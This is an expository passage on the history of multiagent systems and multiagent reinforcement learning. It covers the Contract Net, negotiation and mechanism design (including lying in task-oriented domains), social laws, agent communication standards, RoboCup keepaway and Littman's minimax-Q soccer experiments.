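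The second step is the difficult one. A robot that reconsidered everything whenever a reading changed would spend its time deliberating, like the planners, but one that never reconsidered would stand in front of the shut door until its battery died. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque worked out a logic of commitment for such cases. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) explains that, under this logic, an agent should keep to its plans as long as that is appropriate and drop a plan when it discovers that the plan is infeasible. It also makes sense to drop a plan whose purpose somebody else has already achieved. These rules don't specify how often an agent should check its plans. That depends on how fast the world changes, much as the right amount of exploration does for a learner.

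### One task through the Contract Net

The first problem for groups of agents was deciding who should do what. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, proposed that machines assign tasks by inviting bids. For each task, the *node* (a computer in the network) that offers it is the *manager*, and the node that wins it is the *contractor*. A contractor may split its task and invite bids for the pieces, so the same node is often a manager and a contractor at once.

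Smith's example comes from a simulated network of sensors and processors, spread over a large area, that maps vehicle traffic. Node 25 can process data but has no sensors, so it needs other nodes to collect signals.

| Message | From and to | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Node 25 to all nodes | The task is to collect signals. Bidders must have a sensor and be in area A. Bids must state the bidder's position and the name and type of each sensor. A deadline follows. |
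| Bid | Node 42 to node 25 | Node 42's position; two sensors of type S and one of type T |
| Award | Node 25 to node 42 | Use the two sensors of type S |
| Report | Node 42 to node 25 | The results, either as they become ready or in one final report |

Managers and contractors choose each other. Several managers announce signal tasks, and node 42 ranks the managers by distance, because a nearby one is easier to reach by radio. It waits until just before the nearest manager's deadline, in case a closer one announces a task, and then bids. Node 25 compares the bids and picks a set of nodes that together cover its area with a suitable mix of sensors. There is no central controller, so no single failure can stop the bidding, and if a contractor breaks down, its manager can announce the task again.

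Smith acknowledged several weaknesses. A manager may receive no bids because every node is busy, because the idle nodes rank other tasks higher, or because no node could ever do the task. Repeating the announcement helps in the first two cases but not in the third, so he added a special reply that lets nodes report why they have not bid. Bids are binding, and a node may have several outstanding, so it can win two contracts at once. It then works through them in order of arrival, and an urgent task may wait behind a trivial one. Nodes could be allowed to refuse awards, but then every award would need an acknowledgement. Managers could tell losing bidders that they had lost, but this would steeply increase traffic. On a busy network, announcements can clog the channels while no node is free to answer them. In that case, it works better for idle nodes to advertise for work.

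A more basic limit is that the protocol suits problems that divide into nearly independent parts. It cannot detect when two contractors are interfering with each other. Jennings and colleagues therefore class it as a method of allocating tasks, although Smith called it negotiation.

Other early systems dealt with tasks whose parts depend on one another. In an air traffic study by Stephanie Cammarata and colleagues, aircraft on conflicting courses chose one aircraft to plan safe paths for them all. The researchers compared rules for choosing it, such as picking the aircraft with the most information or the one with the least room to manoeuvre. Under *partial global planning*, agents send one another outlines of their plans and each adjusts its own. Later researchers extended the idea of commitment to teams. In the joint intentions framework, a team is committed to a task only if every member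 has confirmed, and related work required a member that finds it cannot do its part to tell the others. Otherwise, an agent could drop its plan for good reasons and leave its teammates waiting.

### One designer or many

Node 42 reports its sensors truthfully and accepts any task it wins, because the same people programmed it and node 25. Davis and Smith (1981), in *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*, defined *distributed problem solving* as the cooperative solution of problems by a decentralised and loosely coupled collection of problem solvers. If the designer of such a system can show that a behaviour benefits the whole, they build it into every agent.

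That option is unavailable when the agents belong to different owners. Stone and Veloso (2000), in *Multiagent Systems: A Survey from a Machine Learning Perspective*, imagine a company that makes tyres and buys its lug nuts from another. A single program to run the whole process would need the internal details of both firms, and neither is likely to give these to the other's designer. Each will instead build its own agent to represent its interests. Interests can also conflict within one organisation. In a hospital, nurses may want to shorten a patient's stay while X-ray operators want to keep their machines fully used, so a fair schedule needs an agent for each.

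In its narrower sense in the 1980s and early 1990s, *multiagent systems* meant this second kind of case, where no single person can set the preferences of all the agents. Zlotkin and Rosenschein regard the division as one between research questions more than between machines, since a single designer may build competing agents on purpose, and selfish agents may cooperate because cooperation benefits them. Researchers who study agents built by many designers look for rules of interaction that would lead selfish agents to behave well. Economists call this search *mechanism design*.

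The rule for paying the winner of an auction can determine whether agents bid honestly. Suppose a telephone buys each call from the lowest bidder among three carriers, whose costs are 18, 20 and 23 cents a minute. If the winner receives its own bid, the first carrier has a reason to bid above its cost. But if it bids 21 cents, guessing that nobody else will go below 22, it could lose the call to the second carrier, whose costs are higher. All three carriers will also spend money on guessing each other's bids. If the winner instead receives the second-lowest bid, each carrier does best to bid its true cost, whatever the others do. The first carrier bids 18 cents and receives 20. Its own bid no longer affects what it receives, so a higher bid could only lose it the call, and a lower one could only win it calls at a loss. The caller pays two cents a minute more than the winner's cost.

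### A bargain, a lie and a lottery

Gilad Zlotkin and Jeffrey Rosenschein applied the same thinking to bargaining over work. In their *task-oriented domains*, each agent starts with a set of tasks, any agent can do any task, no agent's work interferes with another's, and a known function gives the cost of each set of tasks. A *deal* is a new division of the tasks. An agent's gain from a deal is the cost of its original tasks minus the cost of its new ones. If the agents can't agree, each does its original tasks. A standard rule from John Nash's theory of bargaining selects the deal that maximizes the product of the two agents' gains.

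Two delivery agents, A and B, start at a post office on a circular road eight kilometres long and must return there. A has letters for houses one and five kilometres clockwise from the post office, and B has one for a house at four kilometres. Alone, each would travel eight kilometres. One agent could deliver all the letters in a single eight-kilometre circuit, but no division of the letters would shorten both agents' trips. They therefore toss a coin to decide who delivers everything, which gives each an expected distance of four kilometres.

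Neither agent can see into the other's bag, so they have to declare their letters first. Suppose A hides the letter for the house at one kilometre. It now seems to have only the letter for the house at five kilometres, which is three kilometres away in the other direction, so its round trip would be six kilometres. A cannot reasonably agree to travel eight when it claims to need only six. The only division that helps anyone is for B to take both declared letters, which adds nothing to B's trip because it was going to travel eight kilometres anyway. A then secretly delivers the hidden letter and travels only two kilometres.

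The remedy is to change what counts as a deal. In an *all-or-nothing deal*, one agent does all the declared work, and a lottery decides which. The bargaining is then over the odds. Let p be the chance that A does the work. On the declared letters, A gains 6 − 8p on average, and B gains 8 − 8(1 − p), which is 8p. The product

(6 − 8p) × 8p

is largest when p = 3/8. With probability 3/8, A travels the full circuit and passes the hidden address on the way. With probability 5/8, it still has to make the two-kilometre trip. Its expected distance is 3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25, slightly more than if it had told the truth.

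| What A declares | Kind of deal | Outcome | A's expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both letters | Coin toss for all the work | Each agent has an even chance | 4 km |
| One letter | Fixed division | B delivers both declared letters | 2 km |
| One letter | All-or-nothing lottery | A has a 3/8 chance of doing all the declared work | 4.25 km |

An agent can also gain by inventing letters when the division is fixed, because a false errand in one direction can get it the shorter route. Under the lottery, this tends to hurt the agent, since the one that claims the longer round gets the larger chance of having to do everything.

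Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that no agent can gain by lying under all-or-nothing deals if the domain is *concave*, which means that an extra task never adds more work to a larger set of tasks than to a smaller set within it. The circular road meets this condition. Some domains meet only a weaker condition, *subadditivity*, under which doing two sets of tasks together never takes more work than doing them separately. In these domains, an agent can often gain by inventing a *decoy*, a task it could actually produce if challenged, even without knowing everything about the other agent's goals. A designer therefore has to find out what kind of domain the agents will work in before choosing the rules.

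The proofs depend on strict assumptions. Both agents must know the map, work out the shortest route exactly and honour the result of the lottery, and neither agent's work may interfere with the other's. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) extends the theory to cases where agents want the world in particular states and one agent's actions may undo another's, and it gives the conditions under which cooperation is possible.

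Jennings and colleagues objected that these game-theoretic models treat agents as all-knowing and use a single measure of value, when real negotiators keep their preferences private and haggle over many issues at once. They contrast the models with Katia Sycara's PERSUADER, in which a union, a company and a mediator exchange proposals on wages, pensions and seniority, and argue in order to change one another's preferences. Sycara is one of the three authors, so the comparison isn't disinterested. The objection that agents know everything also fits the early models better than the later theory, where the contents of the bag are private. The objection about many issues holds, but PERSUADER had no comparable proof that agents gain nothing by lying, which matters a good deal when agents serve rival owners.

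### Social laws

This bargaining takes time while the agents are running. Yoav Shoham, Moshe Tennenholtz and Yoram Moses proposed avoiding much of it with *social laws*, restrictions that designers build into every agent in advance to prevent conflicts.

Without traffic rules, two robots that meet head-on in a warehouse aisle one robot wide have to negotiate over which one backs up, and a third may arrive behind one of them while they do. A traffic law could make odd-numbered aisles northbound only and even-numbered aisles southbound only. This would prevent head-on meetings without any robot having to send a message or know where the others are going. A second rule, to give way to a robot coming from the right, would deal with most meetings at the ends of aisles.

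The law makes some trips much longer. If an aisle is ten squares long, a robot on the fifth square that needs to reach the fourth must go up to the end, across, down the next aisle, back across and up again, which takes 19 moves instead of one. A law can also forbid too much. If every aisle ran north, the robots would all end up at the north wall. Designers have to find restrictions that prevent collisions and still let every robot reach every shelf.

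Zlotkin and Rosenschein object that obeying a social law may not be stable. The robots obey because their designers made them, and an agent might do better by breaking the law while everybody else keeps it. A driver gains nothing by breaking a rule to drive on the right when everyone else follows it, as in the common-interest game with the two drivers. But a robot that can see that the one-way aisle is empty saves 18 moves by reversing one square. If a single company owns all the robots, this isn't a problem, because nobody programs them to break the law. If several companies share the warehouse, the law needs either a penalty or a referee.

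### A common language

Smith's nodes could bid for one another's work only because they all understood the same message format. Agents from different makers would need a standard format, and researchers based their standards on an idea from the philosophy of language, that people use speech to perform acts such as requesting and promising. KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, appeared in the early 1990s. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an industry body that began work in 1996, published a rival. In both, a message specifies the sender's act, such as asking, informing or refusing, along with the sender, the receiver and the language of the content. FIPA also issued its own version of the Contract Net, in which managers, unlike those in Smith's version, notify the losing bidders.

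Agreeing on what the words in a message meant was harder than naming the act. Two agents can agree on what a request is but mean different things by "price" if one includes tax and the other does not. Jennings and colleagues called this the ontology problem and considered it open in 1998. Another problem was that FIPA's definitions required an agent that informs another of something to believe it and to intend the other to believe it too. Nobody can check this by watching the messages, so the standard provided no way to detect lying.

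Agents on an open network also had to find each other. Researchers proposed *middle agents*, to which other agents would advertise their abilities. Some middle agents only match requests with advertisements, while others, called brokers, handle the whole transaction. In preliminary experiments, brokers adapted faster when agents came and went, but they made the system more vulnerable to certain failures.

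### In the power grid and at the airport

Some of these designs were put to practical use. ARCHON, a European project, produced a platform for joining separate control programs into a community of agents. One application helped manage an electricity transmission network in northern Spain and was in regular use by 1998. Another helped control a particle accelerator. Jennings and colleagues count ARCHON among the first multiagent systems to be field-tested.

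OASIS, an air traffic system, was in field trials at Sydney airport at about the same time. When an aircraft entered the airspace, the system created an agent for it and gave the agent the flight's details and goals, such as landing on a certain runway at a certain time. Other agents managed the traffic as a whole. OASIS ran on dMARS, a belief-desire-intention system.

Regular use in a power grid is evidence that the methods could meet industrial standards, but weaker evidence that they did better than the alternatives. The survey by Jennings and colleagues gives no figures for delays at Sydney or faults handled in Spain, and does not compare either system with a conventional program for the same job. They admit that agent architectures are quite hard to evaluate against one another. A single organisation also ran each system, so neither tested whether rules of encounter would hold between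 rivals.

### Fixed skills and agreed rules

Few of these agents improved with experience. A belief-desire-intention agent whose stored plan for searching the kitchen had failed a hundred times would choose it again, unless a programmer had told it to keep count. A Contract Net manager ranked bids by a procedure that the programmer had written for each type of task, and the protocol did not require it to record which contractors had failed. In Smith's simulation, a node used the results of its own recent announcements to decide whether to announce tasks or wait for idle nodes to advertise. This was the closest the simulation came to learning, and Smith called even this rudimentary.

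Because a designer had written its skills by hand, the warehouse robot obeyed the traffic law on its first day, without having to learn from collisions, and an engineer could read its plans. But the designer had to foresee the situations the agent would meet, a weakness that Russell and Norvig illustrated with the dung beetle.

Coordination also rested on the assumption that the designers would agree on a protocol before their agents met. The second-price rule works because the telephone applies it to every carrier. The lottery protects B from A's hidden letter only if A's owner has already accepted lotteries, and an owner whose agent was benefiting from fixed divisions would have little reason to accept them. Without such an agreement, an agent would have had to work out how to deal with the others from their behaviour, and most agents of this period could not do this.

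## How the two research lines met in testbeds, competitions and conferences

In 1993 Ming Tan of GTE Laboratories observed that distributed artificial intelligence had studied coordination but not learning by several agents. Reinforcement learning theory, meanwhile, covered only one learner. Tan's experiments had several Q-learners hunt prey together on a grid. Few people worked in both fields at the time, and the two groups had little reason to read each other's papers, because proving that an algorithm converges and designing a bidding protocol are different problems. Shared test problems gave both groups something they could measure.

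### Predators and prey

Tan's grid was a version of the *pursuit domain*, which Miroslav Benda and colleagues had introduced in 1986. In its best-known form, four predators chase one prey across a grid and win when they occupy the four squares around it. Experimenters usually measure the number of moves before capture. This number depends heavily on coordination, because a single predator can never succeed and two predators that head for the same side of the prey get in each other's way. Experimenters can keep the same grid and change one thing at a time, such as how far the predators see, whether they can send messages, or whether they learn.

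Stone and Veloso used the pursuit domain as the running example of their 2000 survey. They sorted multiagent systems by whether the agents are alike and whether they communicate, and illustrated each of the four combinations with predators to match. They first listed learning as an issue for agents that differ and do not communicate, where it raises two problems. One is an arms race, in which each side's improvement forces the other to change again. The other is credit assignment among agents, since the predators can't tell from a capture whose move made it possible.

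The survey helped present learning as a normal part of multiagent research, but it is poor evidence of how common learning was, because Stone and Veloso state that they favoured systems that used machine learning when several could illustrate the same technique. They also call the pursuit domain a "toy". Its rules varied between papers, so results often could not be compared. For example, some experimenters counted a capture when a predator landed on the prey's square, which a single predator can do alone.

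### Soccer and travel bookings

RoboCup, the soccer tournament that began in 1997, was much harder. In its simulation league, each player is a separate program. Every 150 milliseconds it receives a noisy report of what lies within a 90-degree field of view, and every 100 milliseconds it can turn, dash or kick, with some random error. Players can talk only through the simulator, which limits how much they can say and how far away they can be heard. The game combines a reinforcement learning problem, since a goal may come long after the pass that made it possible, with a multiagent one, since eleven players have to act as a team without a central planner.

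Both groups entered teams in RoboCup. Milind Tambe's STEAM applied the theory of joint intentions through about 300 general rules for teamwork. According to Jennings and colleagues, it ran two teams in a military training simulator and a third in RoboCup, so the rules were not specific to soccer. Peter Stone, on the learning side, used *layered learning*, in which a designer divides the game into subtasks and the program learns them in order, starting with the most basic. A neural network learned to intercept the ball, a decision tree learned to judge whether a pass would succeed, and a form of reinforcement learning used those judgements to choose among passes.

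A tournament shows which team is better, but it is a poor way to compare learning methods, because a team that learns well may still lose through weak kicking. In *Reinforcement Learning for RoboCup-Soccer Keepaway*, Stone, Sutton and Kuhlmann (2005) complained that the learning programs in RoboCup belonged to very different teams and often dealt with different parts of the game. Two groups had tried to produce a whole team by genetic programming, which breeds programs by selection and variation. One ended up building on hand-written basic skills, and the other produced some good individual play but little teamwork. In *Keepaway Soccer*, Stone and Sutton wrote that learning the full game from sensors to motors still seemed out of reach.

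The Trading Agent Competition, which Michael Wellman's group at the University of Michigan started in 2000, tested how agents dealt with rivals. Eight programs, each from a different entrant, acted as travel agents for eight clients apiece. They bid against one another for flights, hotel rooms and entertainment tickets, and each program's score was the value of its clients' trips minus the money it spent. A hotel room was worthless without a flight on the right day, so how much an agent should bid for the room depended on the prices it expected for everything else. The scores compared agents built by rival designers, which ARCHON and OASIS had not done.

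Learning was clearly useful here, though not necessarily reinforcement learning. Stone gives the example of a bidding agent that uses regression to predict an auction's closing price, then uses the prediction to evaluate its possible bids. This is supervised learning, because the agent learns from the known closing prices of past auctions.

The Trading Agent Competition also left out much of what automated trading would require. In 1999 Nwana and Ndumu, who worked at BT's research laboratories, described in *A Perspective on Software Agents Research* a software agent that would arrange a trip from England to the east coast of the United States by negotiating with the agents of airlines and hotels. It would have to find those agents, agree with them on what terms mean, and get answers out of old airline databases. Nwana and Ndumu thought researchers were neglecting all three problems. The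 competition's organisers supplied one server and one message format, so competitors didn't face these problems and their scores measured little besides skill at bidding.

### Keepaway: a game small enough to learn

Stone, Richard Sutton and Gregory Kuhlmann reduced soccer to a smaller task that agents could learn and other researchers could repeat. In *keepaway*, one team, the keepers, tries to keep the ball inside a small square while the other team, the takers, tries to win it. An episode ends when the takers get the ball or it leaves the square. The main version has three keepers and two takers on a 20-by-20-metre field, and the score is how long the keepers keep possession.

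The keepers learned only whether to hold the ball, pass it to the nearer teammate or pass it to the farther one. Programmers had already written the skills that carried out these choices and the rule that sent keepers without the ball into open space or after a loose ball. The takers did not learn, and because there were only two, both always ran for the ball.

Each keeper learned separately, from its own view of the field, and could not share experience or policies with its teammates. It described the situation by 13 distances and angles, such as the distance to the nearest taker and how clear the line to each teammate was. Its reward for a decision was the time until its next decision. Over an episode these rewards add up to the time in possession, so maximising its own reward also serves the team's goal. Discounting is unnecessary because episodes always end.

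The learning rule was Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Sarsa uses the value of a′, the action the agent chooses in the new state, whereas Q-learning uses the highest value available there. In an invented example, a keeper expects a pass to lead to 6 more seconds of possession. A teammate collects the ball after 1 second, and the keeper now expects another 7. The error is 1 + 7 − 6 = 2 seconds. With the study's learning rate of 0.125, the estimate would rise from 6 to 6.25 seconds. That estimate also depends on how well the teammates play, and they are changing their policies at the same time.

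No table could hold every combination of 13 continuous measurements, so the keepers used *tile coding*. For the distance to the nearest taker, for example, the program divides the range into intervals about 3 metres wide, then makes 32 copies of this division, each shifted by 1/32 of an interval. Any distance falls into one interval on each copy. Every interval has a weight, and the value of an action is the sum of the 416 weights that apply, 32 for each of the 13 measurements. Distances more than 3 metres apart share no intervals, but two distances 1 metre apart share about two thirds of them, so most of what the keeper learns at one distance carries over to the other.

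### Ten seconds of possession

In early runs the keepers had perfect vision in all directions, and they learned to keep the ball for roughly 15 seconds, compared with 5.5 seconds for keepers that chose actions at random and 5.6 for a simple hand-written rule. Later, more realistic runs restored the simulator's noise and narrow field of view. If a player received no new information about an object, its confidence in the object's position fell by 1 per cent per time step, and it stopped relying on the position once that confidence fell below a half, after about 7 seconds. A keeper that had lost track of its teammates had to hold the ball and look around.

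These restrictions made the game harder for everyone, so Stone and colleagues measured all the policies again. They also wrote a better rule for comparison. Under this rule, a player holds the ball until a taker comes within 4 metres, then scores each teammate by how open it is and passes to the most open one if its score is high enough. A student tried about 30 combinations of the rule's two settings.

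| Keepers' policy | Average possession, in seconds |
|---|---|
| Always hold | 4.9 |
| Choose at random | 6.1 |
| Hand-written rule, before tuning | 8.2 |
| Hand-written rule, after tuning | 9.6 |
| Learned, six separate runs | 9.6 to 11.1 |

Learning the policies took about 25 hours of simulated play, or some 9,000 ten-second episodes. That is quick for a problem of this size, and there was no theoretical guarantee that the learning would work. But the learned policies were only slightly better than the tuned rule, and Stone and colleagues say they found this disappointing.

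Changing the size of the field separated the two approaches more clearly.

| Field, in metres | Tuned rule, in seconds | Learned, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 × 30 | 19.8 | 18.2 |
| 25 × 25 | 15.4 | 14.8 |
| 20 × 20 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| 15 × 15 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| 10 × 10 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

On a large field, the obvious tactic of waiting for the takers and passing to the free teammate worked very well, slightly better than the learners' irregular play. On a small field, keepers using this tactic passed too often and lost the ball. The learners held the ball until the takers had almost closed in, then passed towards two teammates standing close together, so that if one missed the ball the other could usually reach it. The comparison was somewhat biased towards learning, because the learners trained afresh on each field while the tactic's settings apparently stayed the same.

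Stone and colleagues also asked how much of the difficulty came from learning in a group. They had keepers learn from scratch beside teammates that had already trained and no longer changed. One learner with two trained teammates reached its best level much sooner than three learners did, but two learners with one trained teammate took about as long as three. All the teams eventually played about equally well, so simultaneous learning slowed progress without reducing final performance. This evidence is suggestive at most, since it comes from one task with only three runs of each kind.

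Other variations showed how much the result owed to the designers' choices:

- Q-learning eventually found policies about as good as Sarsa's, but took 40 to 50 hours instead of 15 to 20 and varied more between runs.
- Five of the 13 measurements were enough for full performance. When the experimenters added two meaningless random numbers, some teams learned normally and others did very badly.
- Training took about 15 hours with three keepers against two takers, 30 hours with four against three, and 70 hours with five against four.

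Stone and colleagues acknowledge that keepaway was also an easy case of multiagent learning, because all the learners had the same goal and their opponents did not learn. Hand-written play still prevailed in the full game. ATT-CMUnited-2000, a team Stone helped build, came third in the simulation league in 2000 using a hand-written version of keepaway for eleven players, with hand-tuned values.

Keepaway became the testbed its designers wanted. They released the players' code and built support for the game into the standard simulator. Jung and Polani's *Learning RoboCup-Keepaway with Kernels* later reported preliminary results that clearly beat tile coding on the three-against-two game. Researchers who had trained keepers by evolution in the same simulator had written their own passing and running skills, so Stone and colleagues could not tell whether a difference in scores came from the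 learning method or from those skills.

### Workshops become a field

The multiagent community had held its own meetings since the 1980 workshop, and a European series began in 1989. Three larger conferences followed: the International Conference on Multi-Agent Systems in 1995, a conference on practical applications of agents in 1996, and the International Conference on Autonomous Agents in 1997. A journal covering both autonomous agents and multiagent systems began in 1998. In 2002 the multiagent and autonomous agents conferences merged with a workshop on agent theories and languages to form the conference usually known as AAMAS.

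Reinforcement learning researchers continued to publish mainly in machine learning venues, but the keepaway work appeared in both fields. According to Stone and colleagues, parts of it appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2001 and at the RoboCup symposium in 2003, before the full article came out in the journal *Adaptive Behavior*. The US National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the work. In Europe, the European Commission funded AgentLink, a network that connected agent researchers with one another and with industry.

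Textbooks did as much as conferences to make "agent" a common word. Russell and Norvig organised their 1995 introduction to artificial intelligence around agents, and treated planning, logic and learning as ways to build better ones. Sutton and Barto's 1998 textbook defined reinforcement learning in terms of an agent interacting with an environment. A student could therefore study search, logic and reinforcement learning as parts of one problem. Among textbooks on multiagent systems, the collection that Gerhard Weiss edited in 1999 had a chapter on learning, but Michael Wooldridge's *An Introduction to MultiAgent Systems* (2002) did not.

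### How central was learning?

Despite this history, accounts from the time are guarded about how far reinforcement learning and multiagent systems had become one subject. Jennings and colleagues name three main sources of the interest in autonomous agents: artificial intelligence, object-oriented programming and user interface design. They do not list psychology or control theory, which gave reinforcement learning most of its ideas. Their discussion of interactions among self-interested agents includes only two paragraphs on learning.

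Those paragraphs do mention the problem of an environment that other learners keep changing, and they report experiments with Bazaar, a model of negotiation. The agents' combined gains were close to the best possible when all of them learned, and very low when none did. A lone learner did better for itself but reduced the other agents' gains and the total. So the subject was known in 1998, but it was one of many research topics. The learning agents elsewhere in the survey include Maxims, an email assistant that watched how its user handled messages and began to make suggestions only once its private predictions were good enough. It learned from examples, with no delayed reward.

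Nwana and Ndumu started out more hostile but reached a similar view. In their view, most multiagent systems of the 1990s reasoned by rules, planning, logic or constraint satisfaction. They asked how agents could learn which information sources existed and which had become unreliable, and found very little work on it. A few years later, AgentLink's roadmap, *Agent Technology*, put learning last of its nine headings on agent technologies, after planning, communication languages, auctions and negotiation, and gave it about a page.

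The field's growth, including its new conferences in the late 1990s, reflected fashion as well as results, so it is also an uncertain measure of progress. "Agent" became a buzzword in the computing press around 1994, as the World Wide Web took off, and Nwana and Ndumu described one consultancy's market forecasts as wild speculation. They thought that researchers had covered much of the important ground before 1994 and had mostly consolidated it since, though they conceded that many colleagues would disagree. In the first issue of the field's own journal, Jennings and colleagues also reported fears that some aspects of agents were "dangerously over-hyped" and would provoke a backlash like the one artificial intelligence had suffered in the 1980s.

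In 2007, Stone gave learning a much larger role, writing that the development of reinforcement learning was the most significant part of machine learning for anyone building autonomous agents. This view is unsurprising from someone who had spent a decade combining the two. But he reported that reinforcement learning had achieved only a limited number of large successes. Non-experts could by then use supervised learning from a general toolkit, while a designer using reinforcement learning still needed a deep understanding of the algorithms to choose a representation that worked.

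These accounts are all judgements by participants. A count of learning papers at the agent conferences, or a study of who cited whom, would be better evidence, but it is unclear whether anyone has done either for this period. The accounts do support the view that both fields shared the concept of an agent by about 2000, and that multiagent research dominated the conferences with "agent" in their names. Reinforcement learning was central to the study of how a single agent improves, but it remained a minority interest in research on groups of agents, probably until well into the 2000s.

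## Learning against an opponent

The takers in keepaway followed a fixed rule, so what the keepers learned about them stayed true. An opponent that learns is harder to deal with because it keeps changing the probabilities that must stay fixed for Q-learning's convergence guarantee to hold. Researchers call this problem *non-stationarity*.

### Rock, paper, scissors

Suppose a Q-learner plays rock, paper, scissors and scores 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Each round is separate, so there is only one state and no future reward to discount. The opponent has always played rock, and the learner has found the correct values of 1 for paper, 0 for rock and −1 for scissors, so it plays paper.

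Now the opponent switches to scissors. With a learning rate of 0.25, three losses lower the learner's value for paper from 1 to 0.5, then 0.125, then about −0.16, and rock looks best. The learner switches to rock, and the opponent then switches to paper. The learner is always responding to what the opponent used to do. If the learning rate fell over time, the learner would adapt even more slowly.

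More training would not help, because Q-learning produces a *deterministic* policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. Every action in this game loses to some other action, so an opponent that knows the policy can win every round. The way out, as in matching pennies, is to choose at random. If the agent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, its average score is

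- p − s against rock,
- s − r against paper,
- r − p against scissors.

These scores add up to zero, so at least one of them is zero or less. The agent's worst score is therefore at most zero, and it equals zero only when all three probabilities are equal. Playing each action a third of the time guarantees an average of zero against any opponent. But the agent also averages zero against an opponent that always plays rock, which it could have beaten every time by playing paper.

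### Zero-sum Markov games

*Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) extended this reasoning to games with many states. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019), Littman recalled that the idea came from a video game called "sumo". He realised that Q-learning could not produce a good strategy for it, because a player needs some random behaviour to fool the opponent.

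In each state of a two-player *zero-sum Markov game*, the agent and its opponent each choose an action from their own set. The state s, the agent's action a and the opponent's action o determine the reward R(s, a, o) and the probabilities of the next state. The agent tries to maximise the discounted sum of these rewards, while the opponent tries to minimise it. The game reduces to a Markov decision process if the opponent has only one action in every state, and to a game like rock, paper, scissors if there is only one state.

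In a Markov decision process, some policy is at least as good as every other from every state. Most Markov games have no such policy, because how well a policy does depends on the opponent. Game theorists therefore judge each policy by how well it does against the opponent that is worst for it. The best policy by this standard is the *minimax* policy. It need not change over time, but it may have to randomise.

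Lloyd Shapley had defined the Markov game in 1953, calling it a stochastic game. *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes it as the first general model of a game that unfolds over time, and credits Shapley with proving that it has a stationary equilibrium, in which the players' policies do not change with time. Littman learned of the older name only after his paper had appeared, and wishes he had used it. Shapley had also shown that value iteration, the repeated sweeps of dynamic programming, converges for the game, four years before anyone introduced the Markov decision process, the single-agent model that Littman thought he was generalising.

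### One change to the Q-learning update

Littman's algorithm, *minimax-Q*, differs from Q-learning in how it values the state that the agent has just reached.

| | Q-learning | Minimax-Q |
|---|---|---|
| Update | Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)] | Q(s, a, o) ← Q(s, a, o) + α[r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a, o)] |
| Value of the new state | V(s′) = max over b of Q(s′, b) | V(s′) = max over π of the min over o′ of Σ π(b) Q(s′, b, o′) |

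Q-learning sets the value of a state to the value of its best single action. Minimax-Q considers every way of randomising over the agent's actions, finds the opponent's most damaging reply to each, and uses the value of the one with the best worst case. It has to record the opponent's action as well as the agent's, so its table is larger than Q-learning's.

As an invented example, suppose an attacker can go left or right, the defender covers one side, and the table holds these values for the attacker:

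| | Defender covers left | Defender covers right |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker goes left** | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Attacker goes right** | 0.8 | 0 |

An attacker that always goes left is guaranteed only 0.2, and one that always goes right is guaranteed 0. Going left two-thirds of the time gives an average of 0.4 whichever side the defender covers, so minimax-Q values the state at 0.4. A Q-learner doesn't record the defender's choices. If the defender has always covered the left so far, the Q-learner values going right at 0.8 and uses that value to update its estimates for earlier states, but the value is wrong as soon as the defender switches to covering the right.

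Finding the best probabilities requires linear programming, a standard but fairly slow calculation, and minimax-Q repeats it at every step. Turn-based games such as checkers, backgammon and Go don't need it, because each player sees the other's move before replying, so some deterministic policy is always good enough.

### The soccer experiment

Littman tested the algorithm on a tiny version of soccer. Two players stand on a four-by-five grid, and one has the ball. On each turn, both choose to move north, south, east or west, or to stand still, and the program carries out the two moves in random order. A player that tries to enter the other's square stays where it is, and the other player gets the ball. Carrying the ball into the goal scores one point. The players then return to their starting squares, and one of them, chosen at random, gets the ball. The discount rate is 0.9, so a goal is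 worth more the sooner it is scored.

The best defence is to stand where the attacker wants to go. In some positions, a clever defender can forever block any attacker that follows a fixed pattern. To be sure of an opening, the attacker must choose at random, for instance between standing still and stepping south.

Littman trained four policies for a million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with Q-learning. For each algorithm, one policy trained against a player that moved at random and the other against a second learner using the same algorithm. He then froze all four. In the first test, they played 100,000 steps against the random player, with a one-in-ten chance at each step that the game would end in a draw. Next they played a deterministic policy that Littman had written by hand, with simple rules for scoring and blocking. Finally, for each frozen policy, he trained a new Q-learner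 to beat it and then had the two play each other.

| Learning rule | Practice opponent | Wins against random player | Wins against hand-written policy | Wins against own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | Random player | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q | Another minimax-Q learner | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning | Random player | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| Q-learning | Another Q-learner | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0.0% |

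The four policies did about equally well against the random player. If anything, the results favoured Q-learning, since the Q-learner that had practised against the random player completed 11,300 games in the time the minimax-Q policies took for about 7,000, and won nearly all of them. Results against the hand-written policy differed more, but they were misleading. The Q-learner that had practised against another Q-learner came out far ahead, but Littman found that it had learned, by luck, a perfect defence against this opponent. The other Q-learner had learned a strategy that happened to work badly against it. He thought a slightly different opponent would have reversed their positions.

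Neither Q-learner scored a goal against its challenger, because both had learned deterministic attacks, and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. The minimax-Q policies should have broken even, because the game is fair, but they scored lower because a million steps were too few to reach the minimax policy. Littman described the better one as only barely beatable, though it lost five games in eight.

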